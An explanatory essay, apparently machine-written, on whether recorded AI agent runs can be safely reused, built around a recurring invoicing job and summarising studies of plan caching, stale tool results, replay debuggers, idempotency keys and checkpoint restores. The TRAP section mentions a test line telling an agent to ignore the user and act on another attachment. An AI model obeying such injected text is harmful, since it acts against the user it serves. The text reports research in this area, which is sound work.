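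The quarterly invoice would be well above that limit. A correct check would reject the recording almost every time, and the firm would pay for the check as well as the model. The check prevents the wrong bill, but the recording is reusable only if the replay program treats the rate, the amount and the address as inputs and looks up their current values.

A refusal also has to come early enough to limit what the model must correct. If the program discovers the new address just before send_email, the invoice for 920 euros and the matching ledger entry already exist, and the model has to correct both. Checking all the conditions in K₁ before the first write avoids most such cases, but the client's address could still change between that check and the e-mail. A careful program therefore checks all the conditions at the start and repeats the relevant ones before each call that changes something.

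## The case for keeping a model in charge of every run

Suppose that by 2 June somebody has added the remark "Merged with Halden Ltd on 1 May" to the client's row in clients.csv. The developer never wrote a check for mergers. A program that compares every read with the recorded one would detect the change, but it would react the same way to a new telephone number. A model that reads the remark can work out that the invoice should probably go to Halden, or ask someone at the firm.

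People who want a model in charge of every run point to cases like this because checks written in advance cover only the changes somebody foresaw, while a model can respond to anything it reads. They still reuse the old run, but only as a list of steps, and the model fills in each call from current results. On 2 June it would read the new rate and address, multiply the fee by the rate and count thirty days forward. If the ledger showed that the client hadn't paid the March invoice, it could also send a reminder, which no replay of the March recording would do.

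*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) supports the part of this argument that calls for live checks. It deals with agents that store what they learned in one task for use in later ones. When outside data change without notice, nothing prompts the agent to discard an old entry, so only querying the live environment at the time of use can establish whether the entry still holds. But ordinary code can make that query too. A model is worth its cost only if it interprets the result better than code would and then acts on it.

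### How Agentic Plan Caching works

*Agentic Plan Caching* tests how much money reusing plans saves in agents where one model, the planner, decides what to do next and another, the actor, does it with access to the data. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, the large planner accounted for 94% of the cost even when the system reused plans.

When a request arrives, a small model reduces it to a keyword. For example, "compute the average of all numbers listed in an external document" becomes "mean calculation". The program then searches its stored plans for an exact match to that keyword. If it finds one, a small planner adapts the plan to the new request by adding details such as the company and the year. The actor carries out a step, and the planner reads the response and decides whether to continue. This can repeat for up to ten rounds.

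If no keyword matches, a large planner works from scratch. If its run ends in a correct answer, the system turns the log into a reusable template. It first applies fixed rules to discard material such as lengthy reasoning, then uses a small model to remove names and numbers.

Removing names and numbers also removes most frozen values. A template made from the invoicing job might read: "Look up the client's fee and address, get the exchange rate, write an invoice for the converted fee, add it to the ledger and e-mail it." This omits the 920 euros and the old address. But the thirty-day payment term is also a number. If the small model removes it, the planner has to find the term somewhere else in June, and if the small model keeps "1 April", the due date is wrong again.

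The system matches keywords because two requests can look similar when they share a company name but need different plans. Even with keywords, a looser match saves money and loses accuracy. The FinanceBench results were:

| Keyword match required | Requests that reused a plan | Total cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| similarity above 80% | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
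| similarity above 60% | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

The fall in accuracy suggests that a small planner doesn't reliably notice when it has received the wrong plan.

Across five sets of tasks, the system cut costs by an average of 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the accuracy achieved when the large planner did all the planning. On 100 FinanceBench questions, it cut total running time by 27.28%. Finding keywords and making templates added about 1% to the cost.

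Results on GAIA, a benchmark of varied research tasks, are the clearest evidence that the stored plans themselves help. The large planner solved 37.58% of the tasks for $69.02, and the small planner alone solved 19.39% for $3.16. With stored plans, the system solved 36.97% for $16.27. GAIA tasks rarely repeat, so much of the saving came from reusing plans when the agent had to plan again partway through a task.

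Accuracy fell more on FinanceBench than it did on average. When the cache had room for only one template, the system answered 92% of the questions correctly, reused a plan for 2% of them, and cost $3.97. With room for 100 templates, the cost fell by about half and accuracy fell to 85.5%. That accuracy may be acceptable for a first draft of a financial summary, but not for bills.

The researchers also gave the small planner the complete log of an old run instead of a template. It answered only 72% of the FinanceBench questions correctly and cost slightly more, because the small model had trouble using the long, unfiltered history. Raw logs therefore make poor instructions, at least for a small model.

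These benchmarks test a model's answers, so they show that a plan can work with new companies and figures, but they don't measure how often a model reusing a plan sends an e-mail to the wrong person.

### When a reused plan saves money

Reusing a plan doesn't always make a run cheaper. Zhao and colleagues compared EchoPath, their replay system for desktop programs, with Synapse, running both with GPT-5.5 on the same 159 tasks. In Synapse, the model gets an old run in its prompt as an example, but it still looks at the screen and chooses every action.

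| | Tasks completed | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 91.8% | 586,386 | 315.7 s |
| EchoPath | 91.2% | 20,370 | 127.5 s |

The two success rates differ by about one task, but Synapse used 29 times as many tokens as EchoPath. Even with an example to follow, Synapse used slightly more tokens than the first run, which had no example.

*Agentic Plan Caching* saved money mainly because its cached plans let an eight-billion-parameter Llama model do work that otherwise needed GPT-4o. Synapse kept the same large model, which still made every decision. A plan therefore saves more than it costs if it makes a cheaper model good enough or shortens the run.

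The Synapse comparison measures the overhead of keeping a model in charge but hardly tests the benefit. The tasks were the same both times, so there was little change for the model to detect.

The cost of keeping the model may not matter for a job that runs rarely. Even if each run used several times as many tokens as Wang and colleagues estimate, a year of quarterly invoice runs would cost far less than a 40-euro error on one bill. The owner of a job that runs every half hour has much more reason to remove the model.

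### A product called Record & Replay

OpenAI sells a feature that keeps a model in charge, although it sounds like re-execution. According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the user performs a task on a Mac while Codex, the company's agent, records the actions and window contents. Codex then drafts a skill, which is written instructions covering when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result.

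To repeat the task, the user starts a new conversation and supplies the values that have changed, such as the date range for a report. Codex gives the skill to a model as "reusable context for the task" instead of replaying the recorded actions. The model works with whatever tools are available then, and may click different buttons from the ones the user clicked or use a plugin instead of the screen.

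OpenAI advises that, before recording a demonstration, users tell Codex which inputs may vary. It also advises them to add afterwards any preferences the demonstration doesn't reveal, such as default values and decision points. For the invoicing job, the user would then add "payable within thirty days". The company still recommends the feature for workflows with stable steps and clear criteria for success.

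### Whether models notice a result from the wrong context

The case for keeping a model in charge assumes that it will notice when information no longer applies. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ReplayBench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real, unmodified tool result from a different task or an earlier state. Caches, retries and restored checkpoints can cause the same mix-up in practice. In the invoicing job, a live model might call get_rate on 2 June and receive the stored answer of 0.92.

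In the first task of one test, an agent checks attachment A and receives approval for it. In a separate task, an agent must then check and send attachment B, but the software also gives that agent the approval for A. If the agent sends A, a program that inspects the final state counts an error.

The main experiment used eight models, three frameworks for building agents and seven scenarios, including e-mail, banking and file sharing. There were ten trials for each of the 168 combinations. The mean final-state error rate was 0.649, which means that about 65% of trials ended with the wrong outcome. In 64 combinations, every trial did. The averages for individual models varied enormously:

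| Model | Mean final-state error rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.967 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.843 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.219 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.019 |

Each figure covers 210 trials, so Claude Opus 5 made four errors. The choice of framework mattered much less, with averages between 0.607 and 0.686.

The instructions may have raised these rates. Zhi and colleagues print the prompt for one e-mail case, in which the user tells the agent to check attachment B first. The prompt adds that if this check is still in progress and the session already contains an approved object, "you may act now using that object_id". A model that sends attachment A is therefore acting partly on that permission. Still, the large differences between models suggest that some read the approval more carefully than others.

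Models sometimes reject a result that comes from an obviously unrelated task. In the e-mail scenario, GPT-5.5 made no errors when the stray result came from a calendar check, but it made errors in all or nearly all trials when the result came from another attachment check. In the file-sharing scenario, it made errors in every trial, even when the stray result was an approval from an unrelated payment task. A recurring job is a hard case because last quarter's results look almost exactly like this quarter's.

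Some models also resist malicious instructions but accept misplaced results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every time when the researchers added a line telling the agent to ignore the user and act on attachment A, but it sent attachment A every time when they delivered the same approval without that line.

### A right result that has gone out of date

In another test, the approval was for the right file, but circumstances had changed since it was given. This is closer to the June invoice, where the client is the same but the rate has changed. In the file-sharing scenario, 22 of the 24 combinations of model and framework ended in an error on every trial. Three of the 24 used Claude Opus 5, so even that model failed every trial with at least one framework.

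This result reflects the surrounding software as much as the models. A model can't tell from an approval issued on Monday that somebody withdrew it on Tuesday, however carefully it reads the approval. Checking again would help, but only if the software returns the current status instead of the stored one.

Zhi and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.5 would reject an old result if given more information. They used the file-sharing scenario with one framework and ran ten trials per condition. In every condition, the approval was for a different file than the one the agent was supposed to share, so acting on it was always wrong.

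| Condition | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|
| very old result, age fields hidden | 10 of 10 |
| very old result, age fields visible | 6 of 10 |
| the file's state has changed, with no notice of revocation | 10 of 10 |
| notice that the earlier authorisation has been revoked | 2 of 10 |

The age fields contained a version number and a plain label, "high_stale", yet GPT-5.5 still used the result in six trials. With so few trials, the improvement from ten errors to six is uncertain. If the fields had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 9% of such experiments. The revocation notice had too large an effect to dismiss as chance, but two errors remained, and in one of them the model shared the wrong file without mentioning the notice.

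The researchers describe the file state as changing without explicit notification. But in one run described in their appendix, the change was visible to the model, which still shared the wrong file. A general sign of change seems to have had little influence, whereas a statement that the authorisation no longer held usually stopped the model.

### Three rules that brought the errors to zero

The same researchers also tried rules in the tool gateway, the software that every tool call passes through. They left the model's prompt unchanged.

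| Defence | Rule | When it stops the error |
|---|---|---|
| call-ID binding | a result must carry the identifier of the call that is waiting for it | before the model sees the result |
| one-shot ticket | an action that changes something must present an unused ticket from the current session | when the model tries to act |
| world-state epoch | the state number attached to a result must match the object's current number | when the model tries to act |

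With GPT-5.5, each defence reduced errors to zero in e-mail and file sharing. The file-sharing tests included stale approvals, repeated actions and results that arrived in the wrong order. After each blocked attempt, the researchers let the agent get a fresh result and finish the task properly, and no defence blocked this legitimate action.

With tickets or epochs, the model still attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, but the gateway blocked it. Checking only that the result and the task concerned the same object stopped the agent from acting on the wrong file, but let it share the right file a second time in every trial. The equivalent mistake in the invoicing job is billing the right client twice.

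### Whether models repeat a call after time has passed

An agent may also have to decide whether to trust old tool results in its own conversation. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compares this decision with human judgement, using a dataset called TicToc. The dataset has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, which range from facts about planets to live stock prices. In each conversation, the agent has already called a tool, and the user's last question depends on what the tool returned.

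Every conversation comes in three versions that differ in the time before the last question. The gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months in slow ones. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly agreed. The judges preferred a new call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in the other 1,904.

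The score gives both groups equal weight:

score = ½ × (share of the 1,112 on which the model called a tool + share of the 1,904 on which it did not)

A model scores 50% by either always or never calling a tool. Of 18 models, the best scored just above 55% without timestamps. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%, although the dataset included only cases that people found clear.

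Timestamps made most models call tools more often in both groups, even the one where people saw no need for a call. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They seemed to treat the number of messages as a sign of how much time had passed. Reasoning before answering made little difference to the Qwen3 models, and fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp.

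Cheng and colleagues found that stating the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", raised a few models' scores by only 1 to 4 percentage points. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training small open models on 50 of the scenarios worked much better, sharply raising their scores on the other 26.

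### What newer models do with the date

The models in TicToc are now old, and some newer ones check the time without a reminder. Su, Wang and colleagues tested five newer models in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), using conversations in Chinese about appointments. In one, the user books a medical check-up for 6 May and saves notes on how to prepare, then returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The agent can call a clock, and the conversation doesn't show whether the user attended the check-up.

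When the request didn't include the date, the four models with visible reasoning checked the clock in 157 of 168 answers. But of 92 answers in which a model checked the clock after the appointment date had passed, 42 still treated the appointment as upcoming.

The models' reasoning shows that they usually understood the date. Of 346 answers given after the appointment, including some in which the software supplied the current date, 342 included reasoning that stated the date had passed. Yet 116 of those 342 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming, and two models produced 111 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 58 of 87 answers, but the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 84, so not all current models have this problem.

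Su and colleagues also compared matched answers with and without extra information:

| Information supplied | Past appointment treated as upcoming, without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| current date in the request | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| clock result already in the conversation | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| both dates and whether the appointment has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

This looks inconsistent with TicToc, where stating the elapsed time barely helped. But a model told that the appointment date has passed has much less to decide than one told "2 minutes passed", which must still decide whether two minutes matter for a stock price or a planet's radius.

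Knowing that a date has passed doesn't tell a model whether the expected event happened, though. Once the models knew that the appointment had passed, 102 of 189 answers contained wording associated with having completed it, although nothing showed that the user had gone. The count comes from a word search and includes some hedged statements. Similarly, a model that knows the March invoice was due on 1 April still has to read the ledger to learn whether the client paid.

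### When a value changes after the model has read it

A model that starts with current information can still act on an old value if something changes during the run. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests this in two simulated office applications. In one, the agent books a clinic session whose location changes after the agent has read it. In the other, it approves an insurance claim after the policy's limit has changed. The agent can always find the current value by returning to the original page.

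| Task and model | Nothing extra shown | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| insurance claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

The clinic result is the most striking because showing the location itself helped, while a reminder to verify it, with a link to the right page, barely did. That difference remains statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the paper, but the improvement for Claude Sonnet 5 does not.

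Claude Opus 5 handled all ten insurance claims correctly without help, even though it had failed every clinic booking. One likely reason is that the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no similar wording. The applications differ in other ways too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that phrase. It does suggest that "convert the fee at today's rate" is a safer instruction than "convert the fee to euros".

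### Changes that nobody told the model to look for

In most of these experiments, the change concerned something the task plainly depended on, but the remark about the merger has no obvious place in an invoicing job. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit conflict" for a later observation that invalidates an earlier belief without explicitly negating it. "Merged with Halden Ltd" fits that description, since the model has to infer that the old billing details may be wrong.

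Results on how agents handle unexpected information are discouraging. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose environment contained a ready-made solution. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. In more than 90% of AppWorld attempts, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided the solution because it looked like cheating, so the figures may overstate how often they overlooked it.

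*AdaExploreBench* (2026) avoids that difficulty by changing how the environment itself works and asking agents to assess it before and after the change. The agents gave identical assessments both times in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6% of its own. A model that reads the client's row may therefore see the merger and still bill the old company.

### What to show the model on 2 June

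A model is most useful when the current results contain a change that needs interpreting, such as the merger. A formula handles a new exchange rate just as well and costs less. If the client ended the contract by e-mail and the plan doesn't include checking the mailbox, the model is no more likely than a replay to detect it.

For the June invoice, the firm should give the model the March steps without the March values, and let it read clients.csv and call get_rate live. The instructions should include the rules missing from the recording: use today's rate, require payment within thirty days, and send one invoice per quarter. Code can calculate that the last invoice fell due 62 days ago, check whether the ledger shows a payment, and give the model both facts. It can also compare the client's current row with the recorded one and show the model the difference: "New since 2 March: merged with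 Halden Ltd on 1 May." The code can detect this change without interpreting it, and the model no longer has to find one remark in a long file.

The current rate and address should appear again just before the model writes the invoice and sends the e-mail, because the clinic bookings failed when the agent had to remember to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got half of its insurance claims wrong even with the current policy on the screen, so code should still recalculate the 880 euros before the invoice goes out.

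## The case for replaying only in a restored or isolated environment

Giving the model current facts and checking its sums makes the June invoice safer, but the job still runs on live systems, where an error from a missed change reaches the client. People who hold the fourth view would keep recordings away from live systems. A recording accurately describes one state of the world. In this case, that is 2 March, when get_rate returned 0.92 and the client used the old address. If that state is restored, every recorded call makes sense again, including the due date. In any other state, nobody can be sure which calls still make sense, because checks cover only the changes somebody foresaw and models overlook changes included in their input. A developer should therefore restore the recorded state or run no live tools.

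Mistakes do very little harm when replay is limited to a restored or isolated environment. An invoice for the wrong amount affects nobody if it stays in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. But this limit also prevents a replay from sending the real June invoice. Supporters of the limit mostly want replay for debugging, testing, audits and crash recovery, and only crash recovery has to end with live calls.

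### How playback finds the right response

The debugging tool agrepl records an agent by running its program behind a proxy that stores every web request and response, including those exchanged with the model. To replay the recording, agrepl runs the same program again without network access. The program's own code runs as before, but the proxy computes a key from each request and returns the stored response with the same key. Mudasiru ran 250 test replays on five workloads, and the median step took 98.3% less time than in the original runs. Taiwrash suggests attaching a recording to a bug report so that a colleague can reproduce the failure on another machine.

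*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes software that matches each replayed call to a recorded response by the call's arguments and the state of the simulated session. The paper explains that the simplest method, returning responses in their recorded order, can make a test fail for no good reason. Suppose a developer edits the prompt, and the agent now calls get_policy before get_submission. Either order is fine, but get_policy receives the response recorded for get_submission, and the test fails.

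The session state matters because identical calls can have different results. If the invoicing agent reads ledger.csv, adds a line and reads the file again, the second result should include the new line. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. Both reads of the ledger therefore get the same key, and the software needs something more to tell them apart. The key for a model's response covers the whole request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions, so changing one word of the prompt leaves the playback without a stored response. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* advises developers to delete a recording and make a new one when an agent's instructions change significantly.

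A proxy also can't record when the program reads the computer's clock. If the invoicing program puts the current date in its request to the model, a playback on 2 June sends a request that has no match in the March recording. *agentrr*, another debugger, avoids this by recording clock reads and random draws along with the model and tool calls.

### NovaFabric's replay modes

NovaFabric is the recorder whose "mocked" replays called live tools in September. Seyedkazemi Ardebili described four of its modes in the September paper and five in the October technical report, where some of the names changed meaning.

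| Mode | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| forensic | runs nothing and displays the recording | the same |
| mocked | reruns the program with stored model responses and live tools | reruns the program with stored model responses and some stored tool results |
| exact | reruns everything with the same model, software and data | runs nothing and reports whether the recording qualifies for an exact rerun |
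| semantic | reruns with a live model, possibly a different one, and compares meanings | runs nothing and scores the recorded responses by text similarity |
| intervention | not offered | reruns with altered model responses to see what would have happened |

The October version of mocked replay stops by default at any divergence from the recording, including a call without a stored response and a stored response that no call uses. The check for unused responses would reveal that an edited invoicing program had stopped sending the e-mail.

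NovaFabric doesn't isolate the program completely. Tool calls that the recording can't answer may run live if the operator has allowed their type, such as reads or external side effects. In a permissive setting, some model calls may go to the real provider. NovaFabric reports network connections made during a replay but doesn't block them, so a call that it fails to intercept could reach a real mail server. agrepl cuts off the network, so the same call would fail with an error.

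### What playback proves

Suppose the client complains in April that the March bill was too high. A playback can show whether the exchange-rate service returned a wrong rate or the agent misused a correct one. If a developer corrects the program, another playback shows what the new version would have done with the same inputs.

A recording is evidence only of what the recorder captured. The result "sent" proves that the e-mail tool returned that word, but not that the message arrived. The recording must also be genuine. NovaFabric signs its recordings, and verification rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested, but someone who controls the signing key can sign a false recording.

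Playing back part of a run can also show whether a repair works. An agent that fails once may succeed the next time by luck, so a successful rerun doesn't prove that a change to the program helped. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Their software returns recorded results up to a chosen step, ends the replay if a request doesn't match, and runs the rest live. It reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. With the early steps replayed, a single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.15% of the failures, while the best method that restarted the whole task repaired 6.90% in up to three attempts. The researchers say their guarantee for the recorded part holds only if the relevant external state is reset, isolated or restored.

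Playback takes every outside input from the recording, so it doesn't test present conditions. On 2 June it returns the exchange rate recorded in March, 0.92, and would do so even if the exchange-rate service had closed in April. Repeated success in playback is no evidence that the March calls would produce a correct June invoice.

### Reusing a result only after the same history

A sandbox allows a stricter rule for reusing results. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) presents such a rule for training agents by trial and error, where a model attempts the same task several times in parallel and often makes the same calls. In the three kinds of task measured, waiting for tools took between 7% and 43% of the time on average.

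TVCACHE returns a stored result only if the agent has made the same state-changing calls in the same order from the same starting point. If an agent reads a program file, edits it and reads it again, the second read doesn't get the old contents because the edit changed the call history.

When only the beginning of the history matches, TVCACHE looks for a snapshot of the sandbox at the last shared call. If there is one, it copies the snapshot and runs only the remaining calls. Otherwise, it runs the whole sequence in a new sandbox. It saves a snapshot only when repeating a call would take longer than saving and restoring the state.

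By default, TVCACHE treats every call as a possible change. Developers can mark some calls as read-only, and TVCACHE then ignores these when it compares histories. The proof that this is safe makes two assumptions:

1. A tool's result depends only on its arguments and the current state of the sandbox.
2. A call marked as read-only never changes that state.

TVCACHE answered an average of 14% to 25% of calls from storage for command-line tasks, 33% for database queries and 64% for questions about videos, with a peak above 70%. The agents' rewards during training stayed close to those without the cache.

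With TVCACHE, the median time for a command-line tool call fell by a factor of 3.4 to 6.9, although at most a quarter of those calls were answered from storage. According to the paper's appendix, most of the gain came from preparing sandboxes in advance. For database queries, a stored answer took 6.5 milliseconds instead of 56.6, which is 8.7 times faster. The paper's estimate that queries would be 2.9 times faster overall comes from multiplying 8.7 by the 33% hit rate. But two-thirds of the queries still take the full time, so the average falls only to about 40 milliseconds, which is 1.4 times faster.

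The first assumption fails for the exchange rate, which changes regardless of what the agent does. If the invoicing agent started from a restored copy of the March files and made the same first call as in March, TVCACHE would then return 0.92 for get_rate, even in June. An identical history guarantees an identical state only if nothing outside the sandbox can change the result.

### Rebuilding a workspace from a log

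A team that saved no snapshot has to reconstruct the old state from the recording. *Trace2Eval* does this with real coding sessions from June and July 2026 to create tests for newer agents. The log contains the original contents of files that the agent read before changing them. Other agents infer missing files from the surrounding code or download public data. They also determine which software the user already had. A package that the original agent used before installing anything belongs in the starting environment, but if the agent installed it partway through, the replay has to install it at that point.

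The system then replays the original calls, and a model scores how closely each result matches the recorded one, with a maximum score of 1. The agents use low scores to find where the files or the software need repair, and they usually get up to three rounds of replay.

The mean replay score was 0.9175 across 132 of 143 coding sessions, and 119 of the 132 scored at least 0.8. These figures leave out ten sessions that needed unsupported hardware or platforms and one whose assessment was incomplete. Among sessions scored both before and after the repairs guided by replay, the mean before repairs was 0.8192. In a separate check of the restored files, human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 workspaces (82.6%). Because the sample is small, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

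The appendix compares three levels of effort on a smaller set of up to 29 cases:

| Group | One attempt to build | After fixing startup errors | After full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard | 0.075 | 0.530 | 0.821 |
| medium | 0 | 0.846 | 0.917 |
| easy | 0 | 0.987 | 0.932 |

The single attempt scored badly because a failed build counts as zero. In the last column, replay appears to help most in hard cases and make easy ones slightly worse, but the researchers grouped the cases by their scores in the middle column. Cases that scored low partly by chance would tend to rise on another attempt, and those that scored high partly by chance would tend to fall, so the table probably exaggerates both effects.

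An average can also hide the one result that matters. If get_rate scored zero and the invoicing job's other four calls matched perfectly, the replay would still score 0.8. *Trace2Eval* excludes tasks from its final benchmark if they depend on remote systems or password-protected services that it can't reproduce. The high scores are therefore good evidence that a team can rebuild a programmer's workspace, but weaker evidence for jobs that depend on banks and mail servers.

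For a recurring job, the firm could fill the sandbox with a copy of current data instead of the old data. On 2 June it would copy clients.csv and the ledger, let get_rate fetch the live rate, and replace the mail server with one that delivers nothing. If it then re-executed the March calls, it would see a 920-euro invoice addressed to the old mailbox before any client received it. Someone would still have to recognise that the invoice is wrong, and sending a corrected one would require a live call.

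### How a workflow engine resumes after a crash

After a crash, a durable workflow engine such as Temporal runs the workflow's code from the beginning in a new process. When the code reaches a step with a saved result, the engine returns that result without running the step. The first step without a saved result runs live. If the invoicing job had crashed after the ledger entry on 2 March, the engine would return saved results for the first four steps and run only send_email.

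For this to work, the code has to request the same steps in the same order as the original run. Suppose it sends invoices immediately until 5 p.m. and holds later ones until the next morning. It reads the clock at 4:58, starts to send an invoice and crashes, and the new process begins at 5:03. If the code used the current time, it would hold the invoice, and its requests would no longer match the history. The engine therefore supplies the recorded time, as a statement-based MySQL log keeps the original time for NOW(). The model's responses have to come from the history for the same reason.

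The history can't show what happened to a step that was running when the process crashed. If the crash came after the mail server accepted the invoice but before the engine saved "sent", the history looks the same as if the invoice had never been sent. Running the step again may send a second invoice, and skipping it may mean none is sent.

Changing the order in which an agent acts and saves its record doesn't make recovery safer. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between acting and saving. After recovery, 90 workflows went wrong when the action came first, and 93 when the record did. Every failure was timed for the worst possible moment, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

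### How an idempotency key prevents a second payment

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to 50 euros is idempotent, but paying 50 euros normally isn't. A payment service can make payments idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with the request. The service saves the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the saved result and moves no money. After a crash, the client can therefore resend the request with the same key, even if it doesn't know whether the first one succeeded.

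*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected arguments and remembers it for 24 hours by default. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses

k = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

where the payload is the content of the request and the time bucket is a fixed period, such as an hour. Two genuine payments with the same content in the same hour would get the same key, and the service would make only one. A retry just after the hour would get a new key if the software recomputed it instead of saving the old one, and the client might pay twice.

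A recorded idempotency key can also make the June replay fail silently. If the mail service still stores the March key, it returns "sent" without sending anything, and if it has deleted the key, it sends the March invoice again. A key made from the client's number and the billing quarter works better, because retries of the June invoice reuse the same key and the September invoice gets a new one.

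Many services don't accept idempotency keys. In the simulated services of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), only two of the eleven operations that needed protection from repetition accepted one. Without a key, the agent can check whether the first request succeeded before trying again, but that request may still be in transit. The agent could find no payment, send a second request and then have both go through. The paper proves that checking can't guarantee a single payment unless there is a limit on how long a request can remain in transit. If neither a key nor a check can rule out a duplicate, the agent should report the uncertainty or ask a person.

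The leading models in that study didn't treat a timeout as proof of failure and usually checked when a check could help, partly because their instructions required them to act exactly once. Without that instruction, faster and weaker models checked less and repeated more actions. The agents that Zhi and colleagues tested could still share the right file twice, so checking that an action concerns the right object isn't enough either.

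### What restoring an agent leaves behind

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of some of the agent's state. Restoring a checkpoint resets that state but doesn't undo the e-mails the agent has sent or the payments it has made since the checkpoint. The agent may no longer have a record of them.

Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in all. They restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for five problems:

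| Problem after the restore | What it could look like in the invoicing job | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint lacks state that later steps need. | The agent remembers writing invoice.txt, but the file is gone. | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments. | The agent's notes call the invoice checked, but the file is an earlier draft. | 28.2% |
| Something outside has changed. | The agent has an address that the client no longer uses. | 11.4% |
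| A repeated step has a different result. | The model calculates another due date. | 67.7% |
| The agent has lost the record of an outside effect. | The client has the invoice, but the agent thinks it is unsent. | 2.3% |

These figures count differences that could affect the task, so they don't mean that two-thirds of restores caused damage. The last figure probably understates the risk for office work, because few of the benchmark tasks did anything lasting outside their test environment. One system, E2B, which saves the files and memory of a whole sandbox, had neither of the first two problems in any run, but about half of its runs produced a different result when the researchers repeated later steps.

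Wu and colleagues recommend transactions, which make an action and its record succeed or fail together. Where a service doesn't support these, they suggest idempotency guarantees or a permanent record of effects. They also advise saving exact times and versions instead of words such as "now", which appeared 222 times among the 1,357 context-dependent references they found. These saved values suit a replay in a restored environment, but not the creation of a new invoice, which needs new dates.

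### When a restored model words its call differently

An idempotency key works only if the retry carries the same key. Ordinary software can resend the same request, but a restored model writes the request again and may change the wording or create a new reference number. If it does, the service treats the request as new.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by their reference numbers. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. This was a small test with one model, but the paper also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated calls or related problems with side effects for every one. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

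The same study found that a restored agent can recover a single-use approval it has already used. A simulated approval service that checked only the signature accepted the reused approval in both trials. When the service also kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reused approval.

Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that survives a restore. Before a restored agent acts, a small model compares the new call with the log. If only a reference number or timestamp has changed, the software returns the old result. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. The researchers had not yet built this system, and they acknowledge that the small model could misjudge a call.

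A simpler protection is for the software to save the complete request, including its key, before sending it. After a crash, it can resend that exact request, which is safer than having a live model write a new one.

### Deciding whether a restore is safe

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how software can decide before restoring a checkpoint whether the work can still finish properly. In the paper's example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier and tries to merge that work into the current run. Without a record of the earlier actions, the agent could request a second approval or pay both suppliers.

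The checker works from an execution record that the agent can't alter. It lists every way to complete the task within the rules, then removes any that could make a required result impossible to reach safely. The software may allow any of the remaining ways, but no others. If none remain, the checker returns a proof that the change can't be made safely.

Plans that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose a company normally requires approval before it releases software, but in an emergency it may release first and file a report afterwards. A workflow that must keep both options open has no safe rule for the first step, because releasing immediately breaks the normal procedure and forbidding an immediate release rules out the emergency one. The checker therefore rejects the combination.

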